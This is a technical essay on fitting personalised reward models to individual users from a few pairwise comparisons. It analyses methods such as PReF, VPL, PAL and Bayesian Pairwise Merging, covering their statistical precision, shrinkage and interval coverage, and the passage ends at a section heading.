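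Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some participants justified the response they had rejected by citing details found only in it. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response for accurately describing the "brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun".

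This doesn't show that the original choices were unstable, because Wu never asked anyone to choose again, and he lists test-retest stability as future work. A participant who forgot which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had just picked might still pick the same one every time they saw both. Forgetting was easy because the page showed one response with no A or B label and nothing to compare it with.

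The justifications suggest that many people still had their original reasons in mind. Of the 200 justifications, 69 matched the response the person had chosen and 42 matched the swapped one. Most of the rest were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Some people also noticed the swaps without objecting at the time. Nine participants who hadn't reported any described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

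The swap also did not alter the original label, which came from the click before the swap. Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but that experiment measured how wrong labels affect a model, not how often people produce them.

An earlier experiment with faces, which Wu cites, is better evidence for constructed preferences. Johansson and colleagues led people to believe they had chosen a face they had rejected, and these people were then more likely to choose that face later. A chatbot that misrecords a click and then tells the user "you prefer short answers" might have a similar effect.

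### When to personalise and when to ask a better question

Personalisation makes most sense when a user has a fixed preference and reports it with random error, because further answers will then improve the estimate of that preference. It also makes sense after a real change of mind, as long as the system gives more weight to recent answers.

When a user has no opinion, the developer has no personal preference to learn from that pair, and the user loses little by getting whichever response most people prefer. A "no preference" button would let the user say so. If the user has misread the task, the developer needs to reword it, because more answers to the original wording would only measure the misreading more precisely.

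Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. The labels are useful if users will read the assistant's answers in circumstances similar to those in which they compared them. But someone comparing two explanations at leisure may choose the thorough one and then find it useless five minutes before a meeting. A better question would name the situation ("Which would you want just before a meeting?"), so that the system could learn a preference for each situation.

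Some evidence suggests that individual answers are not just guesses. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of those raters' harm judgements, which couldn't happen if everyone were guessing. However, some of the gain may come from learning how strict each rater is, which wouldn't help predict a choice between two responses.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for blind conversations with four chatbots. People preferred a chatbot trained on their own earlier ratings to a generic one, but it did only marginally better than a chatbot trained on everyone's ratings together. The gap could be small because people's tastes are similar, but noisy ratings or changes in taste over the two years would also shrink it.

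## How a reward model is fitted to one user from a few comparisons

The most direct way to fit a reward model to one user is to train a separate model on that user's labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried this with simulated users, a model needed more than 500 comparisons from one user to reach its full performance.

Ten labels are too few to determine a reward model with thousands of weights. Xu and colleagues describe each response with 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model. If a developer gives each number its own weight and fits the weights to one user's ten comparisons, some choice of weights will match the user's answers perfectly, whatever they are, unless some of the comparisons duplicate each other. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model has captured the user's taste, because it could fit ten random answers equally well.

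Most alternatives start with labels from other users. If those labels show that people differ mainly in how much they value brevity and warmth, a new user's labels only have to determine two numbers instead of 4,096. But the model can't represent a taste that none of the earlier users had, such as a wish for answers in rhyme.

### Reward factorisation

Shenfeld and colleagues' system, PReF, takes this approach. It uses a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns several scores instead of one. Each score comes from a base reward function, written φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Nobody decides in advance what these functions measure. Shenfeld and colleagues used six or eight of them and asked GPT-4 to describe what separated the highest-scoring responses from the lowest. Its descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

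Each user has one weight per base function, and the user weights together are called λ. A response's score for that user is

r(A) = λ₁φ₁(A) + λ₂φ₂(A) + …

With the Bradley-Terry model, this gives

P(A over B) = σ(λ·(φ(A) − φ(B))),

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results.

PReF needs labels from many users to learn the base functions. These labels can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where a 1 or 0 in each cell shows which response that user preferred. Training fits weights for each user and feature differences for each pair that together predict the cells. It starts with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that approximates a large table with a few underlying patterns. It then adjusts the network and all the users' weights together to make the recorded labels as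 probable as possible.

The starting point matters because the predictions depend only on the product of weights and features. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, and training can also get stuck in poor solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large weights. When they trained ten models on the same data, leaving out either the penalty or the decomposition made performance vary more from run to run. So a user's model may change when the developer retrains the base functions, even if the user's answers stay the same.

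For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only λ has to be found. If dᵢ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i, the best weights minimise

−Σ ln σ(λ·dᵢ) + (β/2)(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This is logistic regression with a penalty of strength β. It has a single best solution, so fitting the same labels twice gives the same weights.

### An example with three answers

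Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth, and β is 1. A user answers three questions:

| Question | Choice | Brevity difference | Warmth difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Equally warm, different lengths | The shorter response | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Equally long, different warmth | The warmer response | 0 | 1 |
| 3. One shorter, the other warmer | The shorter response | 1 | −1 |

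The weights start at zero. The first label pulls the brevity weight upwards with a force of 1 − σ(λ₁), while the penalty pulls it back with a force of λ₁. The two balance at 0.40. Repeating the fit after each answer gives these results:

| Labels used | Brevity weight | Warmth weight | Predicted chance of choosing the shorter response in question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.40 | 0 | 60% |
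| First two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.11 | 64% |
| All three, with the third reversed | 0.11 | 0.69 | 36% |

Reversing one answer swaps the two weights, and a weaker penalty makes the resulting change in the prediction larger. With β at 0.1, the prediction is 82% after the original third answer and 18% after the reversed one. With no penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because if a set of weights fits all three answers, doubling those weights fits the answers even better. The penalty limits the model's confidence, but in this example it doesn't change which response the assistant would send.

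### Choosing the next question

PReF chooses its first question at random and each later one by uncertainty. It looks for the pair of responses whose predicted score difference could be furthest from the truth, given the answers so far. For a pair with feature difference d, the measure is

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ.

The matrix H adds up the information from earlier questions about each feature, and pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for the choice in question i. In the example, p is 0.60 after the first answer, so the entry in H for brevity is 1 + 0.24 = 1.24 and the entry for warmth is still 1. The uncertainty for a new pair that differs by 1 in brevity is 1/√1.24 = 0.90, compared with 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in warmth, so the next question should be about warmth. The algorithm then has a language model generate two responses at opposite ends of the least certain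 direction.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. But the method selects questions about features that few earlier answers cover, so a single answer can determine a weight. In the example, the second answer alone sets the warmth weight to 0.40 or −0.40. If the user doesn't care about warmth, that answer is a guess, and the fitted model includes a preference the user doesn't have.

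PReF assumes that a user's weights stay fixed and that the user reverses choices by chance, mostly when the two options are nearly tied. It has no term for screen position or wording. Each question depends on earlier answers, so one changed answer can alter the questions that follow, and two sessions with the same person may cover different pairs.

### Finding people who judged the same pairs

The table of users and pairs is useful only if different users judge some of the same pairs. If Ana and Ben disagree about the same two responses, they probably differ in taste, but if they judge different responses, their labels might differ only because the responses do. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, most available datasets don't have several users judging the same pair, so the problem has no well-defined solution.

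Participants in PRISM had their own conversations, so different users did not see the same prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey answers, and judge each pair of responses as 50 different users. This produced about 110,000 labels but covered only about 3% of the possible combinations of user and pair. For their test with 28 volunteers, they used base reward functions learned from another dataset, in which GPT-4o played 84 users with two assigned traits each, such as "concise" and "formal". The volunteers' answers were real, but the model could represent only the kinds of differences between users that it had learned from GPT-4o's simulations.

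Having several users label the same pairs doesn't help if the instructions have removed their disagreement. In a large set of choices between AI-generated images, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, found that users agreed on 94% of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had labelled. They attribute this to the rubric, which told people what to look for. Labels collected this way measure how well people apply a rubric and give little information about how their tastes vary.

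### What other methods store about a user

PReF stores a user as a list of weights. Other methods store something else, or update the weights in a different way:

| Approach | What the system stores | What happens when a new label arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent code | Numbers with no assigned meaning | A neural network recomputes them from all the labels |
| Ideal point | A mixture of a few typical users | The system refits the mixture |
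| Written persona | A description and some past choices | A language model can rewrite the description |
| Quick adaptation | Weights | The weights take one or a few steps from a shared starting point |
| Probability distribution | A range of plausible weights or tastes | The distribution moves and usually narrows |
| Pseudo-labels | Weights and a scale for judging single responses | The system refits both and relabels other responses |

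### Latent codes

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks together. The first, an encoder, turns a user's labelled pairs into a probability distribution over a latent code, a short list of numbers that summarises the user. The second takes a response and a code and returns a score. The networks are trained to predict the user's other labels using the code, with a penalty that keeps the distribution close to a standard starting one. For a new user, the encoder produces the code from their labelled pairs, so no further fitting is needed.

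The method, VPL, can also select the set of pairs whose answers should give the most information about the code. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed.

Poddar and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels given to the encoder represent the user without noise. In one of their datasets, one simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and another always prefers the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two disagree, so a single label identifies the user. The encoder is never trained on a user with mixed labels, so the data don't determine what code it should give such a user. A contradictory label probably does the most damage here when the user has answered only two or three questions.

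The researchers tested how well VPL tolerates wrong labels by flipping labels after training. With a quarter of the labels flipped, VPL still predicted preferences better than a model without personalisation, and its predictions improved with more questions. More questions should help if the flips are independent, because with two questions both labels are correct for only 56% of users, but with eight, correct labels outnumber wrong ones for 89%. Real users' errors may not be independent. A user who always clicks on the left or misreads the question can make the same mistake in several labels.

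### Ideal points

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, places responses in a space and gives each user an ideal point, an idea they take from the psychologist Coombs. The user tends to prefer whichever response is closer to that point:

P(A over B) = h(distance²(B, ideal) − distance²(A, ideal)).

Here h is any increasing function that returns one half when the distances are equal. This naturally describes someone who wants about 200 words and dislikes both 50 and 500. PReF can represent the same taste only if one of its base functions already peaks at a medium length.

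An ideal point in a large space would again have too many coordinates to estimate from ten labels. PAL therefore learns a few prototypes from earlier users and describes each new user as a mixture of them. The shares in the mixture add up to one, so with two prototypes there is only one number to fit. More prototypes allow finer distinctions but need more comparisons, as Chen and colleagues found with simulated users. Before a new user's first answer, the system can use the average of the earlier users.

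Like Bradley-Terry, PAL assumes that users answer more randomly when the two responses are about equally far from their ideal. The mixture also limits the harm from a strange answer, because the user's ideal can't fall outside the range of the prototypes. A contradictory answer does the most damage on a pair that separates two prototypes. Suppose the prototypes' ideal lengths are 100 and 500 words. If a user prefers 250 words to 350, their ideal must be below 300, so the first prototype gets more than half of the weight. The opposite answer would give the second prototype more than half.

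### A persona written in words

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* represents each user as text. For each pair, a language model reasons about which response the user might prefer and why, then predicts the choice. The system discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It does this on ten random subsets of the user's labels and keeps the set of explanations that gives the best predictions on a validation set of the same user's other labels. The language model then writes a persona from those explanations. The system runs ten more trials to select past choices as examples, then adds the persona and examples to the prompt of the model that judges new responses.

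A persona has the advantage of being readable. A user could object to a description such as "prefers brief, formal answers", which is hard to do with a list of weights.

SynthesizeMe treats each label as the user's true preference, so it tries to explain a stray click just like any other choice. The first filter may remove some stray clicks, since the language model has trouble predicting them. But the language model knows nothing about the user in the first round, so the filter also tends to remove sincere but unusual choices.

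A wrong label does the most damage in the validation set, because those labels determine which explanations are kept. The median user in the paper's Chatbot Arena data had seven labelled pairs. If two of those are used for validation and ten sets of explanations each predict at random, there is a 94% chance that at least one set gets both right. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence for a persona, and one mistaken label can make the wrong persona pass.

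### A starting point that adapts quickly

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which uses weights and base functions much as PReF does, but trains the starting weights so that one or a few correction steps can fit them to a new user. For each training user, the system takes one step from the shared starting weights using 10% of that user's labels and tests the result on the other 90%. It then adjusts the starting weights and the base functions so that the same step would have worked better.

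In the update formula that Cai and colleagues give, each label changes the weights in proportion to how surprising it is. If the starting model gives A a 90% chance of being chosen and the user picks A, the change is proportional to 0.1 times the feature difference between A and B. If the user picks B, it is proportional to 0.9 times that difference, in the opposite direction. One surprising choice can therefore cancel nine expected ones on similar pairs. This is desirable when the user really is unusual but harmful when the choice was a mistake. Taking only a few small steps limits the harm, but it also limits the personalisation.

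Inconsistent people can also affect the model that everyone else starts from. Training gives extra weight to users whose labels remain hard to predict after adaptation, so that the model doesn't neglect minorities. Cai and colleagues describe these users as giving "unique or inconsistent feedback", but the two groups need different treatment. Better starting weights can help someone with unusual preferences, whereas someone who answers at random will have an average loss of at least ln 2 (0.69) per label under any model, so training will keep giving them extra weight. In the paper's tests, the extra weight slightly improved accuracy even for the users whose labels the model predicted worst, so any such harm was small.

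### Distributions instead of single weights

PReF gives a user a single list of weights whether they have provided three labels or thirty, although the list based on thirty can be trusted more. Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the model-merging system from Shen and colleagues, tracks how uncertain the weights are. It starts with a prior distribution that favours no feature, and each label makes the weights that predicted it more plausible. The method needs no data from other users because developers define the features in advance, from 16 for stories to 29 for radiology summaries.

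Its choice formula includes a temperature T, which the method also estimates:

P(A over B) = σ(w·d / T).

A higher temperature brings the probability of every choice closer to 50%, which lets the model account for a user's inconsistency. Suppose someone answers the same question twice and picks A once and B once. The probability of that pair of answers is highest when w·d / T is zero, so weights that make the responses equally good become more plausible, and so do high temperatures. Two contradictory labels can't distinguish a user who values both responses equally from one who answers carelessly.

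The method still assumes fixed weights and independent answers. It also divides the feature differences in each pair by the largest of them, so two nearly identical responses count as much as two very different ones. People are least consistent on close calls, but the method gives a careless click on a close call as much weight as a considered choice. The main tests could not show how much this matters, because Shen and colleagues had simulated users judge each pair in both orders and kept only the choices that agreed. This filter can't be used with someone who answers each question only once.

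Variational reward factorisation, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, learns from other users as well. An encoder turns each label into a bell curve with a mean μᵢ and a variance vᵢ, which can be read as an estimate of the user's taste and its uncertainty. In one dimension, the combined estimate is

mean = Σ(μᵢ/vᵢ) / Σ(1/vᵢ), variance = 1 / Σ(1/vᵢ).

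The user's weights then depend on how close this combined curve is to several shared ones, each representing a common style.

Labels with a smaller variance get more weight in the combined mean, so a single contradictory label distorts the mean most when the encoder assigns it a small variance. Suppose nine labels put the user at +1 and one puts them at −1. If every variance is 1, the combined mean is 0.8. If the contradictory label has a variance of 0.1 and the others stay at 1, it outweighs the other nine and the mean becomes −0.05.

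The variance formula also doesn't account for whether the labels agree. Ten labels with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.1 whether they all agree or split five against five. In the second case, the estimate places the user in the middle with fairly high confidence, even if the user has two strong tastes for different situations. A later step partly corrects this, because a user in the middle gets weights spread over several styles, and the training loss then moderates predictions on which those styles disagree.

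### Labels that the model adds itself

PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, adds to a user's few labels by having the model mark unlabelled responses, which are easy to obtain, as ones the user would like or dislike. Bradley-Terry fixes only the difference between the scores in a pair, not their overall level, so PerSPL adds a training penalty that pushes each pair's average score towards zero. This makes scores more comparable across prompts.

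Next, the system fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the response belongs among those the user chose. The curve never falls as the score rises. An unlabelled response gets a positive pseudo-label if its probability is above a cut-off, and a negative one if its probability is below one minus the cut-off. Responses in between get no pseudo-label. The model then trains on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together, and the process repeats. For a new user, only that user's weights change.

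With ten comparisons, the curve is fitted to twenty scores. Suppose the user rejected the highest-scoring response by mistake but chose the next four. Because the curve can't fall as scores rise, it gives all five responses the average value, 4/5 or 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.9, which Xu and colleagues use on a benchmark with nine labels per new user, the mistake stops the system from adding any positive pseudo-labels. With a cut-off of 0.6, which they use on another benchmark with ten labels, the system can still add them.

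The greater danger is a mistake that changes the weights before the system adds its first pseudo-labels. If one stray click makes the model favour short responses, it can label hundreds of other short responses as good, and the next round of training uses those pseudo-labels as further evidence. The real labels still receive 60 to 80% of the weight, which slows the spread of the error. PerSPL assumes that a user is consistent enough for the first fit to be roughly right, since later rounds build on it.

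Xu and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels at random and found that PerSPL outperformed Meta Reward Modeling at every noise level they tested. Its lead was largest when they flipped half, but the labels then contain no information about the user, so this lead can't come from estimating the user's preferences better.

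## How precisely ten or twenty comparisons fix a user's weights

Whichever method a system uses, ten answers contain only a limited amount of information about a user's weights. Statisticians measure it with Fisher information. For a single weight in the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison supplies

information = p(1 − p)d².

Here d is the difference between the two responses on the feature, and p is the probability that the user picks the first response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the general version in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's textbook of the same title). Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the information from one comparison is at most d²/4.

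The more predictable the choice, the less anyone learns from it:

| Chance of the likelier choice | p(1 − p) | Comparisons that equal one 50–50 comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 25 |

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a predictable pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Two nearly identical drafts also reveal little, even though the choice between them is 50–50, because their difference d is close to zero. The most useful pairs differ a lot but are still hard to choose between, such as a much shorter response and a much warmer one.

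### The standard error of one weight

Information from independent comparisons adds up, and the variance of a fitted weight is roughly one divided by the total. Suppose d is +1 when response A is the shorter one and −1 when B is. Then d² is always 1, and if the choices are nearly even, each label supplies ¼. After n labels the total is n/4, so the standard error of the weight is

√(4/n) = 2/√n.

Researchers who design choice experiments also often assume that both options are equally likely to be chosen, because this simplifies the information formula, as *Optimal 2ᴷ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains. The result holds even with several features at once, provided every two features are balanced. For length and warmth, for example, the shorter response must be the warmer one in exactly half the pairs.

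When two responses differ only in length, a user whose true weight on brevity is 0.5 prefers the shorter one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a user whose weight is zero.

| Labels | Standard error | Chance that the fitted weight has the right sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.89 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 99% |

After ten labels, therefore, about one in five such users gets a model that favours long responses. These figures assume normally distributed error, which is crude for ten labels, but an exact count gives a similar answer if length is the only thing that matters. The shorter response wins most of the ten comparisons 69% of the time and loses most of them 13% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, it wins exactly five and the fitted weight is zero.

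A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the estimate after ten labels is exactly 0.5, the interval runs from −0.74 to 1.74, which corresponds to a 32% to 85% chance of choosing the shorter response. For the interval to exclude zero, 0.5 must exceed 1.96 × 2/√n, which requires about 62 labels. Even with 62 labels, the interval excludes zero only about half the time, because half of all estimates fall below 0.5. It takes about 126 labels to exclude zero 80% of the time.

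A stronger preference takes far fewer labels to detect. Doubling the weight to 1 cuts the number needed from 62 to about 16, or slightly more because the choices then split less evenly. Ten labels can therefore reveal a strong dislike of long answers, but they will often miss a mild one.

### Fitting the same person twice

If a developer collects ten labels from each user in March and ten new ones in April, each user's two fitted weights will differ even if nobody's tastes change. The correlation between the March and April weights across users depends on how much the users differ from one another.

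Let τ be the standard deviation of the true weight across users. Each fitted weight is the true weight plus an error with variance 4/n, so its total variance is τ² + 4/n. The March and April errors are independent, so the two fits have only the true weight in common, and their covariance is τ². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation = τ² / (τ² + 4/n).

| Spread of true weights (τ) | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels |
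| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

If τ is 0.5 and the average weight is zero, the two ten-label fits would agree on whether a user likes short responses for only 63% of users, compared with 50% by guessing. For the same τ, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.4 between sessions even if people's preferences haven't changed, so finding that correlation would not by itself show that preferences are unstable.

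Real changes are therefore hard to detect. The difference between two ten-label fits has a standard error of √(8/10), or 0.89. A user who went from mildly preferring short responses (+0.5) to mildly preferring long ones (−0.5) has changed by 1, hardly more than chance alone would produce. Each session would need about 31 labels for a 95% interval for the change to typically exclude zero.

The correlation also depends on how much participants' tastes vary. Graduate students with similar tastes would have a small τ and a lower correlation than a more varied group that answered just as carefully.

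### Shrinking towards the average

Fitting without a penalty often fails altogether when there are several features and few answers, because the weights grow without limit whenever some set of weights predicts every answer. Suppose a user answers ten questions by tossing a coin, and the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways. A model with six features, the number Shenfeld and colleagues used for PRISM, could fit all ten answers perfectly 75% of the time. With eight features, the number they used for their other dataset, it could do so 98% of the time. With twenty answers, these figures fall to 3% and 18%.

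The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the population average. If the true weights and the errors are both normally distributed, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

average + s × (raw estimate − average), where s = τ² / (τ² + 4/n).

The multiplier s equals the correlation between two fits. With τ at 0.5 and ten labels, the system should keep 38% of the distance between a user's raw estimate and the average.

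| Labels | Typical error of the raw estimate | Typical error after shrinking | Spread of shrunken estimates across users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Giving every user the population average would give a typical error of 0.5. The raw estimate's error is usually larger than that after ten labels, and becomes smaller only after 16. Shrinking the raw estimate toward the average is more accurate than using either alone, but it makes users look more alike than they are. After ten labels, the shrunken estimates have a spread of 0.31, compared with 0.5 for the true weights.

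Shrinkage makes the estimated weights more stable without making users easier to tell apart. The typical difference between a person's March and April weights falls from 0.89 to 0.34, but the correlation across users stays at 0.38, because multiplying everyone's estimates by the same number doesn't change a correlation.

Shrinking weights toward the average hurts unusual users most. Suppose the average weight on warmth is 0.5, and one user's ten labels give an estimate of −0.3. The shrunken weight is 0.5 + 0.38 × (−0.8), or about 0.2, so the user gets warm responses even though their answers suggest they dislike warmth. This is the best guess when most such estimates are due to noise, but it is wrong for a user who does dislike warmth.

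PReF's penalty pulls users' weights towards zero, which may not be the population average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises PReF for estimating each user's weights in isolation. The paper also leaves PReF out of its few-shot comparison on PRISM, where users had only 5.7 conversations each on average, because PReF's performance was unstable there.

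Shen and colleagues measured how much the prior in Bayesian Pairwise Merging steadies the weights. They drew three sets of labels from each simulated user, fitted weights to each set, and added up the absolute differences between the fits. The weights sum to one, so this total can range from 0 to 2.

| Labels | Task | With the prior | Without the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | Radiology summaries | 0.11 | 1.00 |
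| 25 | Image captions | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| 25 | Stories | 0.09 | 1.40 |
| 100 | Radiology summaries | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 100 | Image captions | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 100 | Stories | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 500 | Radiology summaries | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 500 | Image captions | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 500 | Stories | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With the prior and only ten labels, the differences were even smaller, at 0.04 to 0.10, so the weights for summaries and stories varied less after ten labels than after 500. This is probably because ten labels barely move the weights from their starting values, so every fit looks much the same. Additional labels pull the weights away from the prior in directions that vary with the sample, and the fits converge only with hundreds of labels.

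With 100 labels, the simulated users preferred the outputs of the model fitted without a prior, even though its weights were less steady. They chose its outputs in 72% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 55% for captions and 57% for stories.

### Weights that the answers leave undetermined

Features of real responses are usually correlated. Detailed answers, for instance, tend to be long. If the more detailed response is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, there is a 60% chance that all ten of a user's comparisons are between a longer, more detailed response and a shorter, less detailed one.

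If this user usually picks the long, detailed response, nobody can tell whether the length or the detail attracted them. Two quite different sets of weights explain the answers equally well:

| Weight on detail | Weight on length | Chance of choosing long and detailed over short and sparse | Chance of choosing short and detailed over long and sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 73% | 69% |
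| 0.1 | 0.9 | 73% | 31% |

The models predict the same choice for every ordinary pair but different choices for the rare ones. Comparing their predictions on typical responses would therefore not reveal that only the first model would send this user a short, detailed answer.

When two features have a correlation of r across the pairs, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). The 95% overlap corresponds to r = 0.9, which raises the standard error after ten labels from 0.63 to 1.45. The standard error is 0.65 for the sum of the two weights, which determines the prediction for ordinary pairs, and 2.8 for their difference, which determines the prediction for the rare pairs.

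A penalty on large weights hides the problem. When all ten pairs follow the pattern, the penalty splits the weight equally between length and detail, and it would do so again if the comparisons were repeated next month. The equal split comes from the penalty, although it would look like a stable fact about the user.

Shen and colleagues prove more generally that if a change in the weights leaves every compared score difference the same, the labels contain no direct information about that change. Their radiology task has 29 weights that sum to one, so 28 can vary freely. Ten comparisons can inform at most ten independent combinations of these weights, which leaves at least 18 that depend on the prior. In the story task, which has 16 weights, at least five combinations depend on the prior.

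Shenfeld and colleagues note another ambiguity in PReF, whose learned base functions can be recombined, with matching changes to the weights, without altering any prediction. Comparing a user's March and April weights number by number is therefore meaningless if the developer retrained the functions between the two.

### How far better questions help

In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, it took more than 40 random questions to match 15 chosen by PReF. If precision depends on total information, each chosen question gave as much information as about 2.7 random ones. Random pairs waste questions when they repeat combinations of features that earlier answers covered, or differ too little on any feature.

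The number of features also matters. With 40 labels per user on PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found that adding base functions improved predictions until there were about six, after which the gains were small. Each extra function can describe a finer difference in taste, but it also needs labels to set its weight.

The evidence that chosen questions work better than random ones comes from users simulated by a language model. In the study with 28 volunteers, the algorithm chose the first 15 questions for everyone, so there was no comparison group that got random questions.

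People might also guess more often on the chosen questions, because these can be unusual or hard to judge. If a user guesses on a share g of nearly even comparisons, the answers carry (1 − g)² as much information as they would without guessing. For example, if the user guesses on half the questions, ten labels carry as much information as 2.5 labels without guessing. If people guessed on 39% of the chosen questions and never on the random ones, the 15 chosen questions would lose all their advantage over 40 random ones.

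### Intervals that contain the true weights

A system that reports its uncertainty could show when it has too little information about what a user wants, and ask another question. But a 90% interval is useful only if it contains the true weight about 90% of the time, a property called coverage. Shen and colleagues tested the coverage of Bayesian Pairwise Merging by simulating users with known weights. The intervals are for each weight divided by the temperature, which describes how random a user's choices are.

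| Method for 90% intervals | Coverage, 10 labels | Average width, 10 labels | Coverage, 25 labels | Average width, 25 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 88.9% | 0.18 | 89.2% | 0.19 |
| The prior alone, with no labels | 89.8% | 0.17 | 89.9% | 0.17 |
| Refitting to resampled labels, no prior | 53.1% | 11.1 | 61.6% | 9.0 |
| Penalised fit with a normal approximation | 99.9% | 3.1 | 99.7% | 2.8 |

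The coverage is close to 90%, but the researchers drew the simulated users' weights from the same prior that the method starts with, and generated the answers with the same Bradley-Terry formula that it fits. Because the simulations matched the method's assumptions, accurate coverage mainly confirms that the calculation works.

The second row shows that intervals that ignored the user's answers did just as well and were slightly narrower. The answers may still have moved the intervals in the right direction, but 10 or 25 of them did not narrow the average interval. This fits the finding that the prior still determines most combinations of the weights after ten comparisons.

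The other two methods show why a prior matters so much with few labels. Refitting a model to resampled labels, a standard way to measure uncertainty, produced enormous intervals that still missed the true value nearly half the time. The normal approximation, which uses the same kind of matrix as PReF's question-picking rule, erred in the other direction.

Coverage fell when Shen and colleagues made the prior wrong. Doubling the setting that controls how strongly the prior favours equal weights reduced coverage for the weights themselves to between 71 and 77%. In another test, three features had weights of 0.3 each and the rest shared the remaining 0.1. Coverage was then 81.1 to 81.4% for stories, which have 16 features. The intervals probably contained the 13 small weights and missed the three large ones, since 13/16 is 81.25%. Average coverage can therefore look acceptable even when the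 intervals miss the weight of every feature the user cares about.

Researchers can't repeat this test with real people, because nobody knows their true weights. They can instead check the model's predicted probabilities, for example whether people choose the favoured response 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. On real answers from PRISM, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports an average gap between predicted and actual rates of 2.7 percentage points for its personalised model and 8.4 for an ordinary pooled one. This does not establish that the estimated weights are right, because many sets of weights can give the same probabilities.

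### When people don't follow the model

The usual intervals assume that a user has fixed weights and answers each question independently. Liu, Shi and Sun list dependence between labels and an incorrect choice model among the main threats to such intervals. PReF creates some dependence by design, since each answer influences the next question.

The table shows what would happen to the simple interval of ±1.96 × 2/√n for a user whose weight is 0.5, under the same approximations as before:

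| What goes wrong | Coverage, 10 labels | Coverage, 20 labels | Coverage, 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The user guesses on a fifth of the questions | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| The weight varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| The question format adds 0.5 to the weight | 88% | 80% | 29% |

After ten labels, the interval is so wide that it usually contains the right value despite the error in the estimate. More labels narrow the interval without removing that error, so coverage gets worse.

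Random guesses do the least harm. They pull the fitted weight towards zero, here from 0.5 to about 0.4, and shrink the other weights in roughly the same proportion, so the balance between features changes little. This may be why Shen and colleagues' intervals still had 87 to 91% coverage for the weights when they flipped 15% of labels at random. The temperature can also absorb this kind of inconsistency. But Shen and colleagues flipped each label independently, so their test doesn't cover a user who always clicks on the left.

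Drift matters more when all the labels come from one sitting. A hundred answers from one busy Monday give a precise estimate only of what the user wanted that day. If the weight varies by 0.3 from day to day, the correlation between fits from different days becomes τ² / (τ² + 0.3² + 4/n). With τ at 0.5, it can't exceed 0.74 however many questions the user answers each day. Twenty questions spread over four days would give a better estimate of the user's long-run taste than twenty in one session.

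A format effect is the hardest to detect from the labels. Suppose that seeing two responses side by side doubles the weight a user gives to completeness, from 0.5 to 1. Every session in that format would include the same shift, so the estimated weights would agree with one another as closely as they would without it, but they would all be too high for predicting what the user values when reading a single answer.

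## How accurate few-shot reward models are, and how accurate they could be

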